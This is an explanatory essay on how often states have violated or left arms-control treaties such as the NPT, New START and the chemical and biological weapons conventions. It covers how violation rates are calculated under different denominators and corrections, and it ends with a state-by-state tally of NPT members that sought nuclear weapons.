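# How often states break arms-control treaties, and what the record can predict

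## What arms-control treaties forbid and how states break or leave them

Arms control is the practice by which states, usually rivals, agree to limit the weapons they develop, test, possess or use. It is older than nuclear weapons. Delegates at The Hague agreed in 1899 and 1907 to outlaw poison gas, but armies in the First World War used it on a large scale anyway. Governments have kept signing such agreements for practical reasons. *What Is Arms Control?*, a primer from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists four: making wars less destructive, getting a clearer view of what a rival holds, saving money on an arms race, and escaping sanctions. Critics reply that a treaty without strong enforcement restrains only the states that honour it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for the US Congress, presents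 this objection alongside the case in favour. The strength of the objection depends on how often states cheat, and counting violations requires defining them carefully.

Compliance is behaviour that matches a treaty's obligations, whatever the reason for it. A state that never wanted nuclear weapons complies as fully as one that gave up a weapons programme under pressure. A violation is an act that breaches an obligation while the treaty binds the state. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against their spread, because they never joined it.

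### Limits, bans and pledges

Some arms-control treaties cap the number of weapons. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Others ban possession, testing or use. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the possession of germs and toxins meant as weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would prohibit every nuclear explosion but would not limit existing arsenals. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but for decades its members could lawfully make and store them.

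What a treaty restricts affects how a violation looks from outside. A state can exceed a warhead limit by ten warheads or by a thousand, and the second is a far more serious violation. It can break a ban on possession inside a single closed building. A sizeable nuclear test produces tremors that instruments in other countries detect. Using a banned weapon in battle leaves casualties and residue, though the attacker may well deny having used it.

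Many treaties combine these restraints. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans both possession and use. The NPT bans possession for all but five of its members. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons but must negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members promise not to acquire any.

Political pledges, unlike treaties, are not legally binding. Each year the U.S. Department of State assesses how well the United States and other countries keep their commitments. Its 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, uses "violation" only for legally binding agreements and "adherence" for all other commitments. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, so the U.S. withdrawal in 2018 should not be counted as a treaty violation. Signing a treaty also does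 not bring it into force. The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the Congressional Research Service counts 35 that have. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have all tested nuclear weapons since 1996, have not signed it.

### The treaties that recur

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from ten agreements. Two international bodies carry out inspections under them, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemical weapons. Diplomats call a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception its "national technical means". The numbers of parties to the biological and chemical conventions come from the yearbook summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), and those for the NPT and the test ban come from the Congressional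 Research Service.

| Treaty | Signed; in force | Parties | What it forbids | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922; 1923 | 5 | Battleships and aircraft carriers above a total tonnage for each navy; oversized new warships | No inspectorate; each navy watched the others | Expired at the end of 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968; 1970 | 191 | Nuclear weapons for all members but five | IAEA | In force |
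| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972; 1975 | 190 | Developing, making or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons | No inspectorate | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972; 1972 | 2 | Nationwide defences against long-range missiles | National technical means | Ended in 2002, when the US withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987; 1988 | 2 at signature | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspectors until 2001; national technical means | Ended in 2019, when the US withdrew |
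| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1990; 1992 | 30 before Russia left | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters above set numbers | The parties, through mutual inspections and data exchange | In force on paper |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1993; 1997 | 193 | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | OPCW | In force |
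| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | 1996; never | 187 signatures, 178 ratifications (May 2025) | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide sensor network; no inspections before entry into force | Not in force |
| Landmine ban (Ottawa Treaty) | 1997; 1999 | About 160 | Using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines | No standing inspectorate; members report on themselves | In force, without five European states that left |
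| New START | 2010; 2011 | 2 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers above set numbers | The parties, through inspections, data exchange and national technical means | Expired in February 2026 |

Some of these agreements are weaker than the last column suggests. SIPRI still listed the CFE Treaty as in force on 1 January 2026, but Russia withdrew from it in November 2023 and the United States suspended all its own obligations a month later. The usual count of 191 NPT members includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. It also includes Iran, whose parliament was debating whether to leave in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The four treaties that have ended all bound small groups of military rivals, where one state's departure can end the agreement for everyone.

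### Five outcomes that one word hides

Someone who speaks of a treaty "failing" may have any of five quite different events in mind.

The mildest violation is a technical breach, such as a late declaration, a missing form or an agreement that a government never got round to concluding. The NPT requires its non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections the IAEA uses to check nuclear material. The State Department reports that, as of 2024, Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia had not brought the necessary agreement into force. This breaches the treaty, but it is almost no evidence of whether any of the three wants a nuclear weapon.

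In a secret programme, a state works towards the forbidden weapon while claiming to comply with the treaty. Iraq did this as a member of the NPT. After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors uncovered a large covert nuclear weapons programme there. The IAEA's annual visits to Iraq's declared sites had missed nearly all of it. Iraq had not yet produced a bomb, so its case does not count as acquisition, which means obtaining a working example of the forbidden weapon. The Soviet Union did acquire forbidden weapons, keeping a supply of biological weapons that it had promised to give up under the biological convention.

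The State Department judged that North Korea was already violating the NPT when it announced its withdrawal in 2003, but North Korea did not conduct its first nuclear test until 2006. Whether it acquired the bomb while still a member of the treaty therefore depends on when one thinks it had a working device and whether one accepts that it had really left.

In an open breach, a state stops doing what the treaty requires and makes little secret of it. In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, including inspections, data notifications and consultative meetings. The State Department called this legally invalid because the treaty had no provision for suspension, then withheld American data in return, which it termed a lawful countermeasure. Ukraine similarly describes the Ottawa Treaty on landmines as "suspended" for the duration of the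 war, though Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Neither state has plainly abandoned its whole treaty. Russia's foreign ministry promised to stay within New START's numerical limits, and SIPRI lists Ukraine's use of anti-personnel mines in 2025 only as alleged.

Finally, a state can withdraw lawfully by giving notice under the treaty's exit clause and waiting out the required period, after which the treaty no longer binds it. The United States left the ABM Treaty this way in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did the same with the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia, and the last of their exits took effect on 20 February 2026. The Polish army can now lay mines that the treaty prohibited it from laying before Poland's withdrawal.

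The term "violation" leaves out withdrawal and includes some breaches in which a state does not abandon the agreed restraint. "Defection" is a better term for any turn away from that restraint, whether by secret violation, open violation or withdrawal. Poland defected from the landmine ban by withdrawing, which did not violate it. Guinea's failure to conclude a safeguards agreement is a violation but not a defection. Counting violations helps establish whether states keep their word, but judging whether they will continue to go without the weapons requires a count of defections, which may be a good deal larger.

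One state can break the same treaty in several ways. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, and by 2016 the OPCW was thought to have seen the programme eliminated. OPCW investigators later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons on several occasions since 2014. Its violations therefore included an incomplete declaration, a hidden capability and repeated use. Syria would appear once in a count of states that broke the treaty, but many times in a count of individual violations.

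### Who decides that a state has cheated

No court routinely rules on whether a state has broken an arms-control treaty. Inspectors can report their findings, and the treaty's members, or a governing board that represents some of them, can vote that those findings amount to non-compliance. The UN Security Council can take up the matter and impose sanctions. Any government can also accuse another at any time.

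Iran's case has involved all of these bodies. IAEA inspectors detected traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, and Iran did not cooperate with the investigation. Since American and Israeli forces bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran has also refused to let inspectors into the damaged sites. On 9 September 2026 the agency's 35-member board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report in 20 years, according to an Associated Press dispatch published by ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against. Both can veto Council action, so it is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and then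 imposed sanctions. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry denies any non-compliance and blames the attacks for the impasse.

Even the date of the offence is hard to establish. The Associated Press dates the board's finding of non-compliance to June 2025 and ties it to the uranium traces, while the Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026 and ties it to the bombed sites. There may have been two findings, since the September resolution forwarded earlier resolutions along with itself, but a careless compiler could easily record only one, or the wrong one.

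The inspectors established that the traces exist and that Iran refused them access. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003. That is an inference, though perhaps a good one. No one has found an Iranian bomb. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has warned that Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% could yield as many as ten bombs, but he added that this does not mean Iran has one.

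Evidence of a violation comes in grades. The strongest is an admission by the state itself, because governments rarely confess to treaty violations they did not commit. The best-known example is President Boris Yeltsin's acknowledgement in 1992 of the Soviet biological programme. Inspectors' findings are nearly as strong when they have entered a site or examined weapons or samples, and the results are open to challenge. "Proven" should refer to these two grades, though even they can leave gaps. Syria's 2013 declaration was an admission, but it was incomplete. OPCW teams that visited Ukraine in 2025 confirmed the presence of a riot-control agent on the battlefield, where the chemical convention prohibits its use, but that finding does not show who released it.

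A vote by a governing board or the Security Council gives a finding legal and political weight but adds no evidence to what the inspectors already had. The accused state's allies can block a well-supported finding, and a majority can endorse a finding even when the evidence is thin.

Accusations by a single government rank below that, because the accuser chooses whom to examine and has its own interests. The State Department's 2025 assessment found the United States in compliance with all its obligations, which may be correct but was to be expected. Some of its findings about other states appear only in secret annexes, where outsiders cannot test them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence for its allegations. The department does at least grade its claims, using "violation"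 when it has reached a determination and "compliance concern" when the facts or law remain uncertain. It found that the evidence did not support a violation of the NPT by Burma in 2024, but it remained worried about Burma's past nuclear work.

A tally of accusations can miss real violations and include false ones, and the two errors may not cancel out. Iraq is an example of both. Before 1991, inspectors had raised no alarm about its nuclear weapons programme, which turned out to be extensive. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments asserted that Iraq still held chemical and biological weapons, but after the invasion American-led search teams found no militarily significant stockpiles.

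Compliance is hardest to verify for biological weapons. The State Department's 2025 report assesses whether China, North Korea, Iran and Russia comply with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but no standing inspectorate can enter laboratories in any of the four countries to confirm it.

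## How to calculate a violation rate

A violation rate is a fraction, and researchers have to choose what to count in each part. Two researchers who agree on every fact can therefore calculate rates of 5% and 25%, and both can be correct. The numerator might include every late form or only secret weapons programmes. The denominator might be treaties, member states, the members able to build the weapon, or years of membership.

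A hypothetical treaty illustrates the arithmetic. It bans a certain weapon and has 100 members, 20 of which have the money, materials and engineers to build the weapon. Members have belonged for 25 years on average, for a total of 2,500 member-years. Inspectors have caught five members running secret programmes, and one of the five obtained a working weapon.

### Four denominators

The crudest rate is the share of treaties that any member has violated. The invented treaty has had violators, so its rate is one in one, or 100%. This method makes more sense when there are many treaties to compare. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, assessed 22 agreements made since the First World War as successes or failures, although success is not quite the same as an absence of violations. Counting by treaty treats one violator among 100 members the same as 60. It also makes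 large treaties look worse, since each extra member might commit a violation.

Counting by member gives a violation rate of 5% (5 in 100) and an acquisition rate of 1%. This is probably what most people mean when they ask how often states cheat. But 80 of the 100 members could not have built the weapon, so their compliance is weak evidence about the other 20. Kaplow (2014) points out in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that a state without uranium deposits or skilled engineers would find it much harder to acquire a nuclear weapon than a state with both.

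If all five violators were among the 20 capable members, the rate per capable member is 25%. If one of the five was too poor to ever finish its programme, only four belong in the numerator and the rate falls to 20%. Researchers have to judge which states were capable, preferably as of the date each joined. A state can become capable through its secret programme, and adding it to the capable group for that reason necessarily raises the rate, because any state added this way is a violator.

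A member-year is one state bound by a treaty for one year. Five violations begun in 2,500 member-years is a rate of 0.2 per 100 member-years. This rate accounts for the fact that a state with two years of membership has had little time to cheat. It can also be used for forecasts if we assume that the risk stays constant. The chance that a given member begins a violation within 50 years is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^50, or about 9.5%. Although each member has only a 0.2% chance of beginning a violation in any one year, the chance that at least one member of a treaty with 100 members does so within the next ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000, or about 86%.

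This rate counts each programme once, in the year it began. If all five programmes lasted ten years, members spent 50 of their 2,500 member-years in violation, which is 2%, or ten times the rate at which violations began. Kaplow's data on the NPT cover 5,662 country-years between 1968 and 2010, and he marks every year in which a member had a nuclear weapons programme, not only the year it started.

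| Denominator | Violations | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | 1 of 1 = 100% | 1 of 1 = 100% |
| Members | 5 of 100 = 5% | 1 of 100 = 1% |
| Capable members | 5 of 20 = 25% | 1 of 20 = 5% |
| Member-years | 0.2 begun per 100 | 0.04 per 100 |

### Which violations and which members to count

Kaplow counts an NPT member as a violator only if it was seeking nuclear weapons. He does not require a finding of non-compliance from the IAEA's board, because he regards that as a political decision, and he leaves out late paperwork. By this standard, nine members had a weapons programme at some point. Including late paperwork would make the violation rate much higher. Non-nuclear members have 18 months after joining to bring their safeguards agreement into force, and Kaplow reports that in 1995 only 55% of all members had a comprehensive one. Even excluding the five recognised nuclear powers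 and the newest members, roughly two members in five may have been in breach.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is usually not yet bound by its main obligations, so it should not be counted as a member in the denominator. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) counts 33 such states for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapons sales, using one database, and notes that United Nations records give 25. Kaplow also excludes the five nuclear powers from his NPT figures because the treaty permits their weapons.

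### Violations nobody has discovered

The five violators in the example are only the ones that inspectors caught. The correction is simple:

true count = known count ÷ share discovered

If inspectors discover 80% of violators, five known cases imply an expected total of 5 ÷ 0.8 = 6.25. That raises the rate to 6.25% of members, or 31% of capable members. If inspectors discover half, the total is 10. If they discover a quarter, it is 20, and every capable member is cheating. Assuming that only capable states cheat, the share discovered in this example therefore cannot be lower than a quarter, and it is presumably much higher.

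Beyond such rough limits, the share is unknown, because calculating it requires the total number of violators, including the hidden ones, which is what the correction was supposed to supply. Programmes discovered late help a little, because they show that a state can hide one for years. But a government that quietly closed its programme and destroyed the files would leave nothing to count. Kaplow notes that when a treaty has few known violations, either cheating is rare or it is hard to detect. A low count is therefore reassuring only to the extent that inspectors would have noticed a violation.

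The share of violators that are detected also changes over time. If better inspections raise it from 40% to 80%, the number of known violators doubles even though no additional state has cheated. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, object for a related reason to judging the NPT only by the absence of violators, since by that standard exposing a cheat counts as evidence that the treaty has failed. Comparisons between treaties have the same problem, because an uninspected treaty may well have fewer known violators than a closely inspected one.

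Because some known cases may be mistakes, one multiplies the known count by the share of cases that are genuine, then divides by the share of real violators that inspectors find. If one of the five accusations is false and inspectors find 80% of real violators, the estimate is 5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 5. The two errors cancel here only because both shares are 80%.

### Estimates from a handful of cases

Five violators among 20 capable members is a rate of 25%, but the sample is small. The usual 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that the data do not rule out, runs from about 9% to 49%. Quoting the 25% without that range implies much more precision than the record supports.

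A record with no violations is harder to interpret. Suppose that none of the 20 capable members had ever cheated. The observed rate would be zero, but the true risk could still be higher. If each state has a probability *p* of cheating, the probability that *n* states all comply is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is approximately 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper bound is about 15% for 20 states and 3% for 100.

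The rule assumes that inspectors would have caught any violator. If they discover only a share *d* of violators, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). For example, if they discover half of violators, finding no violations among 20 states is compatible with a true rate of up to 30%.

An upper bound is not a best guess. For that, a simple Bayesian estimate is

(*x* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1)

where *x* is the number of violators among *n* states. In effect it adds half a violator and half a complier to the record before any evidence comes in, a starting assumption known as the Jeffreys prior. For no violators among 20 states it gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%. For five among 20 it gives 26%, hardly different from the plain 25%, and for one acquisition among 100 members it gives 1.5%. The adjustment matters most when the count is zero or the group is tiny, which in arms control is often the case. Someone preparing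 for the worst should look at the 15% and someone placing a bet at the 2.4%.

### The same governments recur

These formulas all treat the cases as independent, but cases involving the same state are not. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a report card for 1984 to 2020, covers one government's record under several treaties. It includes a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the United States considered a violation of the ABM Treaty, and a 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk that the United States traced to a biological weapons facility. A researcher who pools the two treaties will count the Soviet Union twice. The same leadership and habits of secrecy lay behind both entries, so the second adds less information than a violation by an unrelated state would.

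Statisticians have a correction for this too. Suppose the same 20 capable governments belong to five treaties, which makes 100 pairings of a government with a treaty. The effective number of independent cases is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the 100 pairings, *m* is the five treaties per government, and *r* is the correlation between a government's behaviour under one treaty and its behaviour under another. If there is no correlation, there are 100 independent cases. If each government behaves identically everywhere, there are only 20, and at *r* = 0.5 there are 33. For a record with no violations, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3%, 15% or 9%. Nobody has a good estimate of *r*, but zero is surely wrong.

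Member-years have the same problem, since France in 1985 is much like France in 1984. Kaplow's 5,662 country-years come from fewer than 200 countries, so he groups each country's years together, which widens his margins of error.

One state's violation may also encourage another's. Kaplow compared the number of NPT violators each year with the number three years earlier. In his simplest model, a net increase of one violator over those three years roughly doubled the odds that a given member had a weapons programme, and the result barely changed when he controlled for wealth, nuclear technology, conflicts and alliances. If the count includes the state under study, part of this effect is arithmetic, because a state that starts a programme raises the count itself. The idea is still plausible, and Kaplow (2022) argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions*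 that members are willing to comply only as long as others do. If he is right, violations come in clusters, and a long-run average will be too low for decades with many violations and too high for decades with few.

### Choosing the reference class

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined group of past cases, called the reference class. It serves as a starting estimate for a new case, and the choice of reference class can determine that estimate.

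Suppose a rich member of the invented treaty has a hostile neighbour. The base rate of violation is 5% among all members and 25% among capable members. If eight of the capable members have a hostile neighbour and four of those eight cheated, the base rate for that group is 50%. This group most closely resembles the state in question, but it contains only eight cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 84%. A narrower class is more relevant but gives a less precise estimate, and no formula determines how narrow the class should be.

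Some classes inflate the violation rate because their cases are chosen partly by outcome. A researcher who studies "states that seriously wanted the weapon" will probably identify them by their weapons programmes, and then find that nearly all of them cheated. A list of famous treaties has the same problem to a lesser degree, since some are famous because they collapsed.

Common sense is also an unreliable guide to which traits matter. In Kaplow's data, members with a nuclear-armed ally were more likely to have a weapons programme, other things being equal, although he had included such alliances in his models because their protection might be expected to lower the risk. Having a rival with a nuclear programme made no statistically clear difference. The best way to avoid wishful choices is to fix the class before looking at the outcomes, and to report the rate for more than one class.

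Even a well-chosen rate for members does not measure the effect of membership. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international relations, pointed out that states rarely join institutions that would require them to do things they don't intend to do. The 95 members with no known violation of the invented treaty may never have wanted the weapon. The treaty could then have a 95% compliance rate without having changed anyone's behaviour. This is a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined.

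### What the datasets record

Most available datasets describe agreements, whereas a violation is an act by a state. The largest, from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*). The centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* lists four component datasets from 2024, on agreements, weapons and facilities, verified-compliance mechanisms, and links between agreements. The charts in the centre's *AMC Data* show how many states joined treaties, how long they took and how many withdrew. None shows violations, though the centre names "agreement implementation" among its subjects.

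In this database, Tefera and colleagues use "verified compliance" to mean that a treaty gives an independent body the right to check what states report, not that anyone checked and found them compliant. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, likewise scored 31 of the agreements on six features of their verification rules, such as how much access inspectors have. The INF Treaty received one of the highest scores, but it ended in accusations of Russian cheating and an American withdrawal.

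The political scientist Sarah Kreps compiled a second dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, listing agreements proposed since 1945 and the dates they were signed and took effect. According to Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, it contains 48 agreements, 29 of which entered into force. Budlong used it to study how long agreements last, but warned that an agreement can last without states complying with it, since some have stayed in force despite known cheating. Andrew Reddie studied compliance itself in his dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*. He built an Arms Control Design Dataset to test whether compliance varies with an agreement's type, membership, verification and expiry date.

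Kaplow's data come closest to what a rate per member-year requires, but they cover only the NPT. He took most of his programme dates from a list by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke and added Libya and Syria. He dates the Syrian programme from 2001, but an Israeli air strike revealed it in 2007, so anyone who calculated the NPT's violation rate in 2005 would have missed it.

For other treaties, a researcher has to compile the numerator and denominator by hand. The United Nations' *Disarmament Treaties Database* lists the signatories and parties of multilateral agreements, which gives the denominator. The numerator has to come from inspectors' reports, confessions and case histories, or from the State Department's yearly accusations.

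## Nuclear weapons: how many treaty members sought or built them

The NPT record is short enough to compile by hand because few members are suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) lists six that broke their promise not to: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and South Korea. Syria, which very probably built a secret reactor, makes seven. Of these, only North Korea acquired a bomb.

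The count of known violators has risen as more programmes have come to light. An article on the history and current affairs website History News Network once listed two violators identified since 1970, Iraq and North Korea. Five have been added since that article, and all but Syria had started work before 1990.

### The record, state by state

The table lists the seven, followed by three disputed cases. Several states ratified the treaty before it took effect in March 1970, so the table shows them as bound from that year.

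| State | Bound from | What it did as a member | Quality of the evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1970 | Secretly enriched uranium and designed a bomb | Proven: inspectors' findings after the 1991 war | No bomb; inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania | 1970 | Secretly separated a little plutonium in the 1980s | Proven: a later government reported it | No bomb; the work ended in 1989 |
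| Iran | 1970 | Hid enrichment work; studied warhead design, mostly before 2004 | Hidden work proven; Iran denies a weapons purpose | No known bomb; still a member |
| Syria | 1970 | Built an undeclared reactor, probably to make plutonium | Strong but short of proof: the IAEA judged it "very likely" a reactor | No bomb; Israel destroyed the site in 2007 |
| Libya | 1975 | Bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design | Proven: Libya admitted it in 2003 | No bomb; Libya gave up the programme |
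| South Korea | 1975 | Kept trying to buy a plutonium plant after joining | Declassified records; the end date is disputed | No bomb; dropped the purchase under American pressure |
| North Korea | 1985 | Separated plutonium and hid how much | Proven: inspectors' findings, later nuclear tests | Withdrew in 2003, tested in 2006 |
| *Taiwan (disputed)* | 1970 | Built facilities for separating plutonium | Declassified records | No bomb; gave up in 1976 and again in 1988 |
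| *Yugoslavia (disputed)* | 1970 | Ran a weapons programme from 1982 to 1987 | Historians' research; no finding by inspectors | No bomb; ended the programme itself |
| *Egypt (disputed)* | 1981 | Ran small undeclared experiments with uranium | Experiments proven; no sign of a weapons purpose | No bomb |

Taiwan's case is disputed partly because of its legal status. It ratified the treaty in 1970 as the Republic of China, but the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing the following year, so a researcher who counts only the 191 official members will leave Taiwan out. Yet Taiwan still accepts IAEA inspections, and it behaved much like South Korea.

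The evidence on Yugoslavia is uncertain. *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006), the notes to one of the standard datasets, describes a dedicated effort called "Program A" that ran from 1982 until 7 July 1987. No inspectorate ever ruled on it, and the country broke up a few years later.

Egypt has the weakest case for inclusion on the list. It was seriously interested in a bomb in the late 1950s and 1960s, well before it ratified the treaty in 1981. Jo and Gartzke code Egypt as never having a weapons programme, because it failed to obtain the large reactors it would have needed to produce plutonium. They note that another scholar, Ariel Levite, put Egypt among the countries that "tried but gave up". Both descriptions fit the facts, and Egypt did not violate the treaty under either one, because the treaty did not yet bind it.

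Comparing Jo and Gartzke's programme dates with the dates states joined the treaty shows seven members in breach: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Romania, South Korea, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Adding Libya and Syria, as Kaplow did, brings the total to nine, the same as his count.

Four of those nine (Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan) already had a programme when the treaty first bound them. The other five started one as members. A government might join because it intends to end its programme, or because membership gives it cover and easier access to civilian technology. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart for several years.

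### The rates

The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* puts the number of non-nuclear members at 185. Adding North Korea makes 186, of which seven were violators. That is 3.8%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 7.6%. Counting Taiwan and Yugoslavia as members and violators too gives 9 of 188, or 4.8%.

One treaty member in 186, or 0.5%, has acquired nuclear weapons, if North Korea counts. North Korea withdrew before its first test, so by those dates no state has built a bomb while a member. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a think-tank essay, makes this claim. But American intelligence agencies had believed since the 1990s that North Korea might already have one or two weapons, made with plutonium it separated as a member. Even if they were wrong, counting North Korea seems right, because it did most of the work inside the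 treaty and a rate of zero would hide the one clear failure.

To calculate how often capable members sought or built nuclear weapons, we need a test of capability. Jo and Gartzke use an index of seven indicators, including uranium deposits, steel or aluminium production and experience with reactors. The index counts too many states as capable to provide a useful denominator. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all received the top score for 2001, although none of them could make the fissile material for a weapon.

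The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is making the enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries built a plant that could make one or the other, even if only on a laboratory scale. Five of them are the recognised nuclear powers and three never joined the treaty, which leaves 23 other treaty members. A looser test is whether a country has ever run a research reactor. Sixty-nine had, including 61 non-nuclear members.

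| Group of non-nuclear members | Size | Sought weapons | Same, with Taiwan and Yugoslavia | Acquired them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 186 | 7 (3.8%) | 9 of 188 (4.8%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Have run a research reactor | 61 | 7 (11%) | 9 (15%) | 1 (1.6%) |
| Have built an enrichment or plutonium-separation plant | 23 | 6 (26%) | 8 (35%) | 1 (4%) |

Syria drops out of the last row because nobody has found such a plant there. The 26% is probably too high for capable states in general, because Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea built some of their plants to get a bomb and so entered the group by cheating. The 11% is probably too low, because having run a research reactor puts even Jamaica in that group. Somewhere between one in nine and one in four of the members that could realistically have tried for a bomb did so, but both figures are very uncertain because the numbers are small. For the group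 of 23, the 95% interval is 10% to 48%.

Early members violated the treaty at a much higher rate than later ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, puts membership in 1970 at 64, including three of the nuclear powers. Six of the nine violators were members from that year, about one in ten of the founding non-nuclear members. Of the roughly 125 states that joined later, only Libya, North Korea and South Korea are on the list. This need not mean that newer members are more honest, because the founders have had more years in which to cheat, and many later joiners were small or newly independent states without a nuclear industry.

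If Iran's 1984 restart counts separately, members began six programmes while bound by the treaty in the 5,662 country-years that Kaplow covers. That is about 0.11 per 100 member-years. At that rate, today's membership should have started about five new programmes in the past 25 years, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%. But the last known start is Syria's, which Kaplow dates to 2001. Either the risk has fallen or some programmes remain undiscovered. Syria hid its reactor for years, so a recent programme or two could easily be missing from the count, but five missing programmes would be much more surprising.

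### When a programme starts and stops

Researchers mostly agree on which countries had weapons programmes, but agree much less on when. Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year a country's highest decision-maker authorised it to the year that person's government called it off. When they have no such order to go by, as is often the case for secretive states, they use the year nuclear activity noticeably increased, which includes buying a reactor or building an enrichment plant.

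This rule can classify an electricity programme as a weapons programme. Iran first appears in the data in 1974, when the Shah's government founded an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States. The Shah may well have wanted the option of a bomb, but neither step breached the treaty. Marking Iran as seeking weapons from 1974 to 1978 adds five years of violation on weak evidence.

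Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, who compiled the other standard dataset, classify each country as not interested, exploring, pursuing or acquiring. A state that studies the option is exploring. It is pursuing if it goes further, for instance by making a cabinet-level decision to build a weapon or by working on parts that have no other use. Researchers can therefore choose how strict to be, whereas Jo and Gartzke's yes-or-no coding fixes the threshold in advance.

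Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, also separates exploring nuclear weapons from launching a programme. He documents each date, gives plausible alternatives and points out where his dates differ from other scholars'. He counts 31 countries that at least explored the idea, 17 that launched a programme and ten that acquired weapons, but his summary of the paper on another research centre's website gives 16 programmes. Jo and Gartzke's list has 21 countries, including wartime Germany and Japan, but omits Libya.

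Whether South Korea violated the NPT, and for how long, depends on when its nuclear weapons programme ended. Jo and Gartzke date the programme to 1971–1975, and South Korea ratified the treaty on 23 April 1975. In a dataset of whole years, 1975 is both a programme year and a membership year, so South Korea counts as a violator for one year. If the programme ended before ratification, South Korea never violated the treaty's ban. If it lasted until 1976, as the dates in the Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* imply, South Korea was in breach for many months.

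The later date looks more accurate because South Korea did not cancel its purchase of a French plutonium-separation plant until January 1976, after the United States had worked with France and Canada to block such sales. Buying the plant openly, under safeguards, would have been legal, so whether South Korea broke the treaty depends on what President Park Chung-hee intended to do with it. Not counting South Korea as a violator lowers the violation rate from 3.8% to 3.2% of all members, and from 26% to 22% of those that built an enrichment or plutonium plant.

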